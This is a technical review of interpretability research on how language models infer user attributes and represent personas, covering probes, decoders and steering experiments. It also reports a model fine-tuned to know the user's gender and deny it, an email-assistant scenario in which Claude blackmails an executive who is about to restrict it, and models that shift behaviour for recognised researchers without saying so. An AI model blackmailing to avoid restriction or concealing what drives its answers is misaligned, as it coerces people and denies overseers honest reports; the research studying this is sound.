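*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, looks for a model's beliefs about its user in ordinary replies rather than in answers to direct questions. It defines a *revealed belief* as the user attribute that the model's answers to further requests take for granted. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has revealed a belief that the user lives in Japan. A second model reads the answers and judges which value of the attribute they assume.

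Choi and colleagues trained a decoder to recover such beliefs from a model's activations. The decoder starts as a copy of that model. It receives the model's activations in place of some of its own, along with a plain-English question about one of these beliefs, such as the one about the user's nationality, and generates an answer in words. One decoder can therefore handle many attributes, including some that were not in its training data.

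Choi and colleagues used synthetic training data. In each example, a system message reveals something about the user, such as how often they exercise, and the user then asks a question whose answer should depend on it. They kept an example only if the model's reply showed the intended attribute, and did so more strongly than without the system message. For Llama-3.1-8B, 78,964 of 399,232 examples passed, about a fifth. Many of the rest may have been questions that the model could answer without considering the user. Still, labelling every example by its system message would have attributed beliefs to the model that most of its replies didn't show.

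To test real people, Choi and colleagues used conversations from PRISM. They added a request for a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user, and separately one for the user's obituary, and kept the conversations where both replies pointed to the same gender. Suitable requests were hard to find. When they asked for a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, whoever the user was. They found no workable requests for other attributes or for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. What a model attributes to a user evidently depends a good deal on what it is asked to write.

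On these conversations, the decoder for the 8B model matched the user's real gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the model was asked directly. Kimi's result was 58.6% on a different selection of PRISM chats. These three quite different methods all score around 60%, which may be near the limit of how accurately gender can be inferred from PRISM conversations.

The decoder matched the revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the real genders of PRISM participants. The decoder seems to follow the model's guess more closely than the facts about the user, as a method for reading beliefs should. It had more input than the probe, since it uses the activations at every token of the user's last message, while the probe uses only the middle-layer activations at the five tokens that open the assistant's turn. But the probe had the advantage of being trained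 on PRISM, which the decoder was not.

Choi and colleagues also trained linear probes on the synthetic data and tested them on data in other formats. The probes did worse than a decoder trained on the same attributes, so at least some of the difficulty in moving from invented users to real ones comes from the probes, not just the data.

A decoder this flexible could infer the user's gender itself, which is the problem linear probes are supposed to avoid. It is a complete language model that has learned how men and women write, so it could make the inference even if the activations carried only the user's words. Its predictions would tend to agree with those of the model under study because it began as a copy of that model, so the 73% result alone doesn't rule this out. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), also from Transluce, limits the decoder's input by first reducing the activations to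 a small number of active concepts. Its first training stage uses ordinary web text and needs no labels or invented users.

For the 70B model, the decoder matched the real gender of PRISM users only 47% of the time, no better than always giving the most common answer. Asking the model directly did far worse, at 26% for open questions and 6% for multiple choice. Random guessing would beat 6%, so the larger model must have been systematically avoiding "male" and "female". This is a problem for Belief Self-Distillation, because its labels come from multiple-choice questions. Holmov and colleagues tested it only on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which mostly still answer such questions.

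### A model that knows the user's gender and denies it

The best way to check a method for reading a model's beliefs would be to test it on a model whose belief is already known. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built such a model, with a known belief about the user's gender. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions about topics such as health guidelines and lifestyle, where the right answer depends on the user's gender. In one version, every answer suited a woman, and in another, every answer suited a man. No example mentioned the user's gender, so the model had to infer it to predict the answers. Further examples taught it to reply that it had no idea when users asked about their gender.

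To confirm that retraining had taught Gemma the user's gender, Cywiński and colleagues gave it new questions with two possible answers, one right for women and one for men. The questions didn't indicate the user's gender. The original Gemma scored about as well as guessing. The retrained versions scored about as well as the original did when its prompt stated the user's gender.

This model responds with a denial when asked for the user's gender, so direct questions, open or multiple-choice, may produce a false label. Its responses to requests that depend on gender reveal the belief. Although the case is artificial, it shows why beliefs measured by asking and beliefs measured by behaviour need separate names.

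Cywiński and colleagues used methods other than linear probes on these models. One was the *logit lens*, which treats a vector from a middle layer as if it came from the final layer and lists the words it would predict. Another was a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave the resulting words or features, along with a transcript, to a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, and had it guess the user's gender.

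On ordinary requests, this information generally helped the smaller model guess correctly, while the same information from the original Gemma didn't. Both models process the same kind of text but only one has the belief, so the wording of the conversation can't explain the difference. This makes the control stronger than any available for role-played chats. Researchers could test a gender probe trained on role-play in the same way. If the probe detects the model's belief, it should return "female" for the version trained on answers for women, even when the user's message gives no hint.

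However, these models were trained to hold the same belief about every user's gender, and that belief is fixed in their weights. A chatbot has to infer a real user's gender from the conversation. Narrow training can also leave traces in a model's activations that make a secret too easy to find. To reduce these traces, Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as many unrelated chats.

The methods worked less well when users asked about the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the model can refuse such questions without using the secret, so the information appears in its activations only some of the time. The same could happen in ordinary chats. A probe at the end of a message about spreadsheets might find no information about the user's gender, but the model might still base its answer on an assumed gender two messages later, when the user asks what to wear to a wedding.

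## Does the model act on what the probe reads?

Small open chatbots give different answers when researchers push their activations along a user probe's direction. It is harder to show that a chatbot relies on that direction in an ordinary chat. For that, researchers have to leave a real cue in the conversation, cancel its effect on the activations and see whether the answer changes back.

### Steering with a user probe

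Steering replaces an activation vector x with

x + N·v

where v is the probe's weight vector for one attribute value and N sets the strength of the push. In the toy model with three-number activations, x was (2, −1, 0.5) and the weights for "this user went to college" were (0.9, −0.4, 0.6). With N = 1, the steered vector is (2.9, −1.4, 1.1), and the probe's probability of college rises from 0.88 to 0.97. The test is what the model then writes.

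Chen and colleagues tested this on LLaMa2Chat-13B in 2024, with 30 questions for each attribute. They steered the model towards different kinds of user at layers 20 to 29, with N = 8, and GPT-4 judged which answer fitted which user. The table gives the share of questions for which GPT-4 matched the answers correctly.

| Attribute | Steering with control probes | Steering with reading probes |
|---|---|---|
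| Age | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gender | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Education | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.93 |

If steering had only disrupted the model, GPT-4 would have had to guess which group each answer was meant for, so the directions must carry something specific to each group. In one example, a user asks how to get from Boston to Hawaii. The model suggests a direct flight when steered towards an upper-class user, but says there are no direct flights when steered towards a lower-class user. Whether direct flights exist doesn't depend on who is asking, so one of the two answers is false, and the user can't tell that a guess about their income produced it.

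The control probes steer the model better than the reading probes, even though they are two or three points less accurate at reading. Steering succeeded on 117 of the 120 questions with the control probes and on 105 with the reading probes. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since only the control probes are trained on activations from the moment when the model is about to answer an ordinary request. A direction that helps the model complete "I think the age of this user is" may not be the one that affects its answer when it recommends a flight.

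Steering could also work by a simpler route than changing the user model. One researcher trained age probes on Llama-3.2-3B using Chen and colleagues' conversations, then looked up the vocabulary words closest to each probe's direction. These words suited the corresponding age group. Adding the "child" direction may just make childish words more likely, regardless of how the model represents the user. This explains a reply full of dinosaurs quite well, but it doesn't explain a false statement about flights as well.

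### From a cue to an answer

In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) describe the behaviour with a causal model in which the language model infers the user's background from cues in the message, and the inferred background shapes the answer. The inferred background is a *mediator*, a variable through which the cues affect the answer. Jin and colleagues treat it as impossible to change directly, and devise a method to estimate its effect from outside the language model. Researchers with access to a model's activations can instead edit what they suspect is the mediator.

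The 2025 workshop paper by Chen and colleagues does this for several open chatbots, in two steps:

1. **From the user to the activations.** Linear probes measure how the activations differ between role-played users with different attributes. Chen and colleagues also delete single words from a user's message and record how far the probe's prediction moves.
2. **From the activations to the answer.** They keep the request the same, steer along the probe's direction and compare the answers to 120 requests.

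Chen and colleagues report that steering had the same effects on the model's answers as stating the user's attribute in the prompt. When they gradually raised the socioeconomic reading, the prices of the items the model suggested also rose gradually. Both results count against the idea that steering just breaks the model in a way that happens to look like personalisation.

Both steps can succeed even if the cue doesn't affect the answer by this route. Suppose a user's hints about money move the activations by 1 unit along the class direction, but the model's recommendations change only after a move of 4 units. The probe would detect the hints, and a push of 8 units would change the recommendations, but in an ordinary chat the hints would not change them. An added vector can create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce, and a strong push makes this more likely.

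*What gives you away* tries the reverse experiment on a single message. Adding one emoji to the question about flight turbulence moved the gender probe from 0.88 "male" to 0.90 "female" and made Llama-3.2-3B's reply put more weight on anxiety and reassurance. When the researcher kept the emoji but steered the activations back towards "male", the emphasis on anxiety disappeared.

This comes closer to testing mediation, because the emoji is still in the message and only its supposed effect on the activations has been removed. But the steering raised the probe's reading to 0.998 "male", well above the 0.88 it gave before the emoji was added. In logits, the steering moved the reading about twice as far as the emoji had. Anxiety may be missing from the reply because the steering made the model represent the user as much more strongly male than it had originally, rather than because it cancelled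 the emoji's effect. Steering the reading back to exactly 0.88 would be a fairer test.

### Changing the model's answers about its user

Holmov and colleagues test whether steering changes a model's beliefs about its user, which they measure with multiple-choice questions. To steer from "male" to "female" with Belief Self-Distillation, they compute the average compressed vector for conversations with users the model believes to be men, and another for those with users it believes to be women. They then subtract the first average from the second and use the write map to add the difference to the activations.

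The experiment covered 86 pairs of attribute values, with 50 test items each. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering flipped 78% of the model's answers. The same procedure with raw activations flipped 21%, and a random vector flipped 13%. The advantage over raw activations was smaller on the other two models, at 23 percentage points on OLMo-3-7B and 13 on Qwen3-8B. Qwen's answers are also easy to disturb, since random vectors alone flipped 27% of them.

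The comparison with raw activations somewhat favours the new method, because training had fitted its write map, but not the raw activations, to questions of this kind. The write map itself matters. Holmov and colleagues found that, with the same steering direction, the learned map did better than a random one on 85 of the 86 pairs for Llama, 71 for OLMo and 62 for Qwen.

Steering also changed, on average, 37% of Llama's answers about the 12 attributes that were not the target. Some of this spillover may reflect associations that the model makes anyway, such as between schooling and income, but it is larger than the effect that raw activations had on their own target. If a model's advice changes after it is steered towards "female", we can't be sure that gender caused the change, because steering may also have changed the model's representation of the user's income or mood.

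Most of this evidence concerns answers to questions about the user. For ordinary replies, Holmov and colleagues mainly give examples, such as a story whose main character changes and travel suggestions that become cheaper. A model's inferences about a user's intentions also affect whether it refuses a request.

### Cancelling a cue that is still in the conversation

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) run the reverse experiment on many conversations. GPT-4o wrote 50 scenarios in matched versions, each ending with a request for five films. In the cued version, each of the user's five messages hints at the same group through things like food, slang or hobbies, but never names it. The neutral version keeps the topics but replaces the hints with filler. Five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answered both versions.

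Hints that the user was Black or a child changed which films all five models recommended, while hints that the user was white changed no model's recommendations. This could be because the models already assume a white user, or because the labelling scheme doesn't count the films they usually recommend as white.

To find the layers involved, Yan and colleagues copied the last token's activations from the cued conversation into the neutral one, one layer at a time, and measured how closely the model's next-word probabilities then matched those of the cued conversation. At the ten layers that gave the closest match, they measured how much the two conversations' activations differed. The films changed more when the activations differed more. This correlation reached 0.87 on Llama-3-8B for hints that the user was Asian, but was weak where the films hardly changed.

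This kind of correlation uses only the size of the difference, not its direction, so it would also appear if striking hints disturbed everything in the model more than faint ones did.

The removal experiment is more informative. Yan and colleagues average the differences for one attribute over all conversations, take out any overlap with a second attribute, and scale the result to length 1. Calling this direction v, they replace each activation vector h with

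h − α(v·h)v

The product v·h is the amount of h that lies along v. With α = 1, the formula deletes that amount exactly.

On Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction in conversations that hinted at both race and age lowered the share of race-associated films by 0.128, or about two fewer films in every three conversations. Removing a random direction changed the share by 0.001. The hints were still in the text, so the race direction must play some part in how they affect the choice of films.

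However, that figure comes from α = 5, which changes 1 unit along v to −4 units. The drop in race-associated films grew steadily with α, so exact deletion (α = 1) had a smaller effect. The largest effects therefore come from pushing the model hard in the opposite direction, and the earlier doubt about pushes stronger than any natural cue applies to them too.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether they could remove one attribute's influence without changing the other's. In seven of the 18 combinations of model, attribute pair and target attribute, films associated with the target became significantly less common. In three of those seven, films associated with the other attribute stayed about as common as before. The cleanest case was Mistral-7B, where removing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-associated films by 0.169, while the share of race-associated films rose by only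 0.004. On Qwen3-8B, removing race from conversations that also hinted at age lowered the share of race-associated films by 0.130 and the share of age-associated films by 0.104.

It is still unclear whether the direction represents the user at all. If someone mentions a Kwanzaa celebration and the model recommends films about Black Americans, the model may have inferred the user's race or just continued the topic. Yan and colleagues accept both explanations and don't claim that the model infers an identity first. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topics predict a model's advice better than demographics do, which makes the topic explanation hard to dismiss.

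Another result from Yan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. For conversations that hint at two attributes, they tried to reconstruct the change in activations from the changes that each set of hints causes alone. The fit averaged 0.65, where 1 is perfect, but fell to 0.10 when they used the changes from a different conversation about the same groups. If every hint that a user is Black moved the activations towards one shared representation of a Black user, the other conversation's changes should have worked nearly as well. Most of the change seems to depend on the particular hints, and the removal experiment acts on the smaller part that the conversations share.

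The films also changed less than one might expect from the activations. With hints at two attributes, they changed 28 to 38% less than the sum of the changes from each hint alone.

### Salaries, symptoms and book recommendations

Some of the largest reported effects of steering concern money. In tests published in 2026, steering three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B) towards a higher socioeconomic status raised the salaries they recommended by 141%. The models also recommended higher salaries to men, and used less encouraging language with a woman who asked whether to apply for a job.

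Without steering, the effect can almost disappear. In the PRISM chats with real people, belonging to different demographic groups added only $3 to $14 to the gap between Gemma's salary recommendations for two users. This is compatible with the steering result, because real chats reveal little about most users and a steering vector can push a model much further than a chat does. We need unsteered conversations to measure how differently a model does treat two people, since steering only shows how differently it could treat them.

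Outsiders can't steer the strongest models, so these tests varied the prompts given to GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The stereotypes were easy to find in fiction. When the models wrote about characters and were given only their names, they gave José an income of about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. But when users with these names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both. The models also advised users with six different names to take chest symptoms seriously and get checked, in all 40 replies.

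The most informative test used two users who never stated their class. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and an apartment that was hard to heat. Both asked the same salary question, and the researcher then asked the model to estimate each user's income. Gemini estimated $800,000 to $1 million a year for the first user and about $85,000 for the second, though it had advised salaries of about $147,500 and $145,000 respectively. Claude's estimates and advice followed the same pattern. GPT declined to estimate an income but named Aspen and boarding school as clues.

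A tenfold gap in estimated income came with a gap of under 2% in the salary advice. The researcher guesses that later training limits when the stereotypes can affect an answer but hasn't removed them. Alternatively, Gemini may have estimated the incomes only when asked, in which case it had no estimate to use when giving salary advice. The salary someone should ask for in a new job also depends mainly on the job, so there was little reason for the advice to differ.

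Requests about taste gave different results. The models were more likely to recommend romance novels to a user who wrote "looking for a book rec" with a smiling emoji and two exclamation marks, and science fiction and thrillers to one who asked bluntly. When asked afterwards, they described the first user as probably a woman, sometimes citing the emoji. Travel advice focused more on safety and wellness for users with a feminine style, and more on adventure and nightlife for users with a masculine style. Gender isn't the only explanation for the book recommendations, because the emoji may also suggest a light mood, and someone in a light mood might well want a romantic comedy.

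These tests can't establish that frontier models discriminate less than small ones, because the method changed along with the models. Only the small models were steered. A fair comparison would give the small models the same two users and salary question as the frontier models, without steering.

Frontier models change their behaviour when they recognise a particular person. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) told Claude who its user was through an email address and a short memory file, as the coding tool Claude Code does in normal use. They tested 280 identities on tasks where the user's identity shouldn't matter. When the user was identified as a well-known AI researcher, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems.

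The effects were larger than average for a few people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence with her than with an ordinary user, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. The shifts are small, and the models had little to infer because the users were named. But the shifts occur in current commercial systems without steering.

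Users are unlikely to learn about such influences from the model. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2025) found that chatbots made racially stereotypical recommendations both when users stated their identity and when they only hinted at it, and that the chatbots did not disclose the influence. In the main tests by Zhong and colleagues, the model's written reasoning mentioned recognising the user in 0.84% of 14,066 trials. Most recent GPT and Claude models mention it in under 3% of their reasoning, although their behaviour still shifts.

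### A user's age in the activations and in the model's answers

Experiments on Llama-3.2-3B using Chen and colleagues' age conversations found a wide gap between the probe's readings and the model's answers when asked the user's age. If the model could use the information the probe reads, one might expect the two to agree.

The probe took an average of two turns or fewer to detect a change of user, and it detected a switch to an adolescent immediately, even when nobody announced it. However, the test included only eight conversations for each kind of switch, such as child to adult, and the switch was announced in four of them.

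The model's own statements were far less accurate. When asked directly, it nearly always answered "child", so it was right about the children and mostly wrong about everyone else. In a second version, the model had to include in its reply the code word for the user's age group, a string of six random characters. Accuracy was again low, and highest for children.

The researcher interpreted this to mean that the model has the information but can't retrieve it. But if the probe only detects traces of the user's wording, the model may never have formed an estimate to retrieve.

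Steering helps somewhat to choose between the two. When the researcher pushed the activations towards the user's real age group, the model named the right group more often. Accuracy on the code words also rose, and it fell when the researcher pushed away from the real group. The simple route could explain the gain in naming the group, since adding an "adult" direction may make the word "adult" more likely. But the code words have no connection with age outside the prompt, so the model seems able to use the direction as an input to a further step, at least when the push is strong enough. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show how much of the gain depends on the direction.

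Llama-3.2-3B's statements about the user's gender match its probe's classifications much more closely than its statements about age do. *What gives you away* reports that after a single neutral message, the model answers that the user is male 78% of the time, and the probe classifies 85% of such messages as male. The wide gap for age may be due more to the model's tendency to answer "child" than to a general inability to report on users.

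### TalkTuner and its users

Chen and colleagues built their dashboard, TalkTuner, on the assumption that people would want to see and change these readings. It shows the reading probes' estimates beside the chat and updates them as the conversation goes on. If the user changes an estimate, the system steers the model with the control probes, and the model writes its next answer for the kind of user selected.

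The 19 participants in the 2024 study tried an ordinary chatbot, one with the display, and one with both the display and the controls. Overall, they liked seeing the estimates and felt more in control. Changing an estimate and comparing the answers also helped them notice biased behaviour they would have missed in a single answer.

Some participants also found it uncomfortable to learn that the chatbot was making inferences about them, and the display raised worries about privacy. Hiding the display would not settle those worries, because the activations would still carry the same information. But the display adds a risk by turning a pattern that only a trained probe can read into a plain label for someone's income or schooling, which anyone with access to the screen or the logs could see.

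When a user corrects an estimate, the system pushes the activations along a direction learned from role-played characters, at a strength chosen to make the answers differ clearly. The user probably expects the chatbot to stop being wrong about them, but a person on a low income who correctly changes "upper class" to "lower class" on the display may then be told that there are no direct flights to Hawaii.

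## What changes when the probe's target is the model's own output?

The default assistant has no age, so nobody can correct a probe's estimate of it the way a user can correct a chatbot that gets their age wrong. To train a probe on the model's side of a conversation, researchers have to take the labels from another source, such as the persona in the system message, a judge's reading of the replies, or the model's description of itself.

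Whether a probe classifies a model as harmful can depend on whether the probe's labels came from the model's behaviour or from its self-description. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studies models that behave badly in many situations after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. It trains one probe to predict harmful behaviour and another to predict how the model assesses itself. Both probes work, but their directions are almost at right angles, and neither works consistently on the other's data.

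A user's message exists before the model processes it, whereas the model's reply comes after the activations that produce it. Each word the model writes then becomes part of the input for the next. A probe that targets the model's output could therefore be detecting an instruction, a plan for the coming reply, or words the model has already written.

### One conversation, four reading points

In the earlier conversation, the model was told to play Rosa, a 40-year-old tutor, and helped a 70-year-old man with fractions, but it sounded about 15. A researcher probing for the speaker's age could record activations at four points.

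| Reading point | Text added since the previous point | What a high score could show |
|---|---|---|
| End of the system message | The instruction to play Rosa | A copy of the instruction |
| End of the user's message | The question about fractions | A copy of the instruction, or an effect of how the user comes across |
| Last token before the reply | Only special tokens | Either of these, or a plan for the reply |
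| Average over the reply's tokens | The reply | Any of these, or recognition of text already written |

A probe trained on assigned personas should return "adult" at all four points, while one trained on a judge's reading of the replies should return "adolescent". If the second probe returns "adolescent" before the model has written anything, it can't be reading a copy of the instruction, which gives the age as 40. But it still may not have detected a plan to write like an adolescent, because it may be picking up the model's representation of the user as a child.

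The model receives no new information about either speaker between the end of the user's message and the last token before the reply, so if a probe does better at the later point, the improvement must come from what the layers compute there. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compared these two points in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling 171 emotions, averaged its activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They used the resulting vector for each emotion as a probe.

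One test of the vectors used eight messages to which the assistant's emotional response should differ from the user's. In one message, a user who hasn't slept for 24 hours plans to drive through the night to save on a hotel. The vectors' readings at the full stop near the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with their readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The readings at the colon predicted the average reading over the first 20 tokens of the reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the punctuation that ends the user's message.

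So which speaker a probe describes can depend on where in the conversation it is read. The 0.87 figure is weaker evidence that Claude plans its reply for a particular user. The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight conversations, and if most of Claude's replies share a warm tone, the probe's readings at the colon and in the reply will match partly for that reason.

### A plan, or a good guess from the prompt?

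Some features of a reply are predictable before it begins. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt to predict six features of the whole reply, including its length, the number of reasoning steps in a maths solution, and which animal appears in a story. They chose features that couldn't be inferred from the reply's first token. The probes did clearly better than guessing on chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and they still worked when the test questions came from a different dataset. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, so a linear probe wouldn't necessarily find the same information.

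A hard maths problem takes more steps whoever solves it, so a classifier that sees only the question might predict the number of steps quite well. The choice of animal is better evidence of a plan, because the request calls for an animal but leaves the choice to the model. Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own replies, which they did badly, while the probes did much better.

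When probes predicted the animal or the correctness of a multiple-choice answer, their accuracy was high at the start of the reply, lower in the middle and high again near the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this pattern as an overall plan, then word-by-word writing, then a phase in which the accumulated text makes the answer apparent. The rise at the end doesn't require a plan, because by then the probe can draw on most of the reply.

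In those experiments, the model always chose its most probable next word, so each prompt led to exactly one reply. Chatbots normally pick each word at random, weighted by its probability, so the same prompt can lead to many replies. The activations before the reply's first word are identical every time for a given prompt, so a probe on them can't predict which reply will follow. At best, it can predict how likely each kind of reply is.

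Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it acts as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who is about to restrict it is having an affair. They ran six versions of this prompt 50 times each. The "desperate" vector was already more active at the colon in the versions that led to blackmail more often. With only six prompts, this correlation is suggestive at best, but steering the model by adding the vector made blackmail substantially more common, and subtracting the vector made it rarer.

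Researchers can reword an instruction to check that a feature isn't just copying it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down Gemma 3 4B's activations at the five tokens between the user's turn and the model's. They looked for features that differ between the default assistant, four assigned personas (among them a janitor and a dog) and characters in a story. They then replaced "You are" in the system message with "You're" or "Respond as" and discarded features that stopped responding. At the last token before the reply, 18 features in layer 9, 83 in layer 17 and 90 in layer 22 passed this and their other tests, so information about the speaker builds up there with depth. However, the rewording leaves the persona itself in the prompt, so a feature that responds to the word "dog" would still pass.

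### Advice that a probe predicts and the model doesn't give

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, report a large gap between what a probe finds before a reply and what the reply shows. They gave OLMo 3 7B 1,652 posts in which people on Reddit describe a situation. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the fitting style of advice with a balanced accuracy of 65.4%, while the model's replies showed that style 30.8% of the time. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each style, so rare styles count as much as common ones.)

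The "fitting" style comes from what a person on Reddit replied. Kumar and colleagues had a judge model, Gemma, score each human reply for how comforting or challenging it was, and for whether it respected the facts and the person's own judgment. The two scores define five styles:

- **Healer** comforts and **Stoic** challenges, and both respect the facts and the person's judgment.
- **Technician** gives neutral, practical help.
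- **Enabler** comforts without doing so, for instance by accepting unsupported claims.
- **Doomer** challenges harshly and offers no way forward.

They then relabeled every Enabler as Healer and every Doomer as Stoic for the probe, which left three classes. If a top-rated reply sneered at the poster, the label is "Stoic", meaning that a constructive challenge would have been right.

The label is therefore a judge's classification of somebody else's reply, converted to its constructive form, rather than a description of the model's own output. Also, popular advice on Reddit isn't necessarily good advice.

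Most of the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on the model's deeper processing. A probe on the averaged input word vectors reached 59.9%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The activations at the end of the prompt add 5.5 points. Word vectors are enough to identify a topic, and some topics call for practical help more often than others.

The comparison between 65.4% and 30.8% also favours the probe. In each round, the probe learned how Reddit users tend to reply from about 1,300 labelled posts, while the model was not asked to match them. The model's replies are scored more strictly too. The probe chooses among three styles, but the judge can assign a reply any of five. Enabler and Doomer always count as wrong, even if the reply exactly copies a human reply in one of those styles.

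| Fitting style | Probe correct | Reply correct |
|---|---|---|
| Healer | 64% | 32% |
| Stoic | 75% | 5% |
| Technician | 57% | 56% |

There is no gap for practical advice. For comfort, much of the gap may come from the strict scoring, because in a sample of 400 posts about 40% of the model's replies were Healer and 44% were Enabler. The scoring matters less for challenge, because the model almost never challenges people constructively, even when a probe can predict from the prompt that a human would have done so.

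Kumar and colleagues then trained the model further in several ways and fitted a new probe to each version. They trained one version to imitate the human replies. They trained another on model-written replies selected to match the human style, and then on a judge's ratings of quality.

| Version of the model | Probe before the reply | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.4% | 30.8% |
| Imitates human replies | 67.8% | 23.4% |
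| Selected replies, then quality ratings | 62.3% | 44.9% |

The version with the best replies has the lowest probe score, and the version with the worst replies has the highest. The differences in score are small, but the score clearly doesn't rise with the quality of the replies. It mostly measures how well a classifier can predict, from the situation, what people on Reddit would do. To predict the model's own style, a probe would need labels from its replies.

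### Thirty personas over fifteen turns

Sun and colleagues test whether a probe on the last token before each reply can identify which of 30 assigned personas the model is playing. They compare the linear probe with a classifier based on *cosine similarity*, a common measure of how closely two activation vectors align, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This classifier finds the ten labelled activations most similar to a new one and chooses the most common persona among them. The table gives the AUC at the deepest layer they tested.

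| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine, all directions | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Cosine, ten directions taken from the probe | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Cosine, ten directions with the most variation | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Cosine does worse because large differences between activations outweigh small ones. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is large when the topic is money, the second is large when the topic is a hobby, and the third is 1 for a cheerful persona and −1 for a gloomy one. The cheerful persona on money is (10, 0, 1), the gloomy persona on money is (10, 0, −1), and the cheerful persona on a hobby is (0, 10, 1). The two money vectors have a cosine of 0.98 although their personas differ, while the two cheerful vectors have a cosine of only 0.01. A linear probe with weights (0, 0, 1) uses only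 the third number, so it separates the personas perfectly.

The last two rows of the table support this explanation. Restricting the comparison to ten directions from the probe's weights recovers much of the lost accuracy. Restricting it to the ten directions along which activations vary most works slightly worse than using every direction, just as keeping only the first two numbers in the example would remove the persona. Subtracting the average activation first makes almost no difference, so the cause isn't an offset that all the vectors share.

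Statisticians have long known that the directions with the most variation aren't always the ones that separate the classes, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The result still matters in practice because researchers often use cosine similarity to compare personas, and a low score doesn't show that a model no longer represents its persona.

The probes' scores should be compared with the text's wording floor, which is effectively 1.0 because the system message is still in the input. All three probes score below it. Their scores measure how much of the instruction a weighted sum can still recover at one token deep in the network. Sun and colleagues didn't score the replies, so Qwen's 0.73 doesn't show that it plays its personas less faithfully than Llama.

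They also tracked the personas over time, using cosine similarity within ten fixed directions from a probe trained on all turns together. Between the first and fifteenth turns, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.87 for Llama and from 0.73 to 0.68 for Mistral, and it stayed at 0.64 for Qwen. They had decided in advance to count a change of more than 0.03 as instability, so Llama and Mistral failed the test. The instruction may fade as the conversation moves away from it, or the models may slip out of character. Judging the replies at each turn would help to separate these explanations.

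Sofroniew and colleagues tried to detect emotions that a character has been assigned but doesn't show in the output. They wrote dialogues with a preamble describing how a character feels, and trained one linear probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character had been assigned, whether or not the character expressed it. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe was right 71% of the time when the character showed the emotion, 76% when the character hid it, and 39% when the character talked about a neutral topic. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. But the natural texts that activated the probe most strongly had little to do with emotion, so Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

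### Persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a direction for a character trait, such as empathy, computed from a model's own replies. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced the method in 2025, and *Neural Transparency* (2025) applies it to a Llama model. As in *Persona Matters*, the model replies under system messages that ask for either the trait or its opposite, and a judge model filters the replies. At every layer, the method then averages the activations over all the tokens of each reply and subtracts the average for the opposite-trait replies from the average for the trait replies.

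The probe direction is v = m₊ − m₋, where m₊ and m₋ are the two averages. Suppose empathetic replies average (1.2, 0.4, −0.3) and cold ones (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), so that v = (1.0, −0.1, −0.4). A new reply with an average activation of (1.0, 0.5, −0.2) has v·x = 1.03, and one with (0.3, 0.5, 0) has v·x = 0.25, so the first reply is more empathetic by this measure.

When the target is the model's own output, the result is an amount, with no cut-off and no correct answer. A demographic probe sorts a user into one of several categories, one of which is correct. A persona vector compares replies with each other, and the only standard is a judge's decision about which replies showed the trait. Persona vectors are therefore easy to extend to traits that nobody could look up in a questionnaire. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) computes vectors for 53 traits, including 17 for a model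 acting as a clinician, such as premature reassurance and over-pathologizing.

The vector is also simpler to compute than a probe. Logistic regression searches for weights that separate the two groups of replies, whereas the vector is the difference between the groups' average activations. That difference includes everything that distinguishes the groups, so if empathetic replies are also longer, length becomes part of the "empathy" vector.

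Here too, researchers can choose where to read the activations. *Persona Matters* computes three versions of each vector, using the average over the prompt, the prompt's last token, and the average over the reply. Its experiments use the reply average. A vector from the prompt average would largely reflect the two opposing instructions. A vector from the reply average reflects what the model wrote, but it may detect the trait in any text, regardless of who wrote it.

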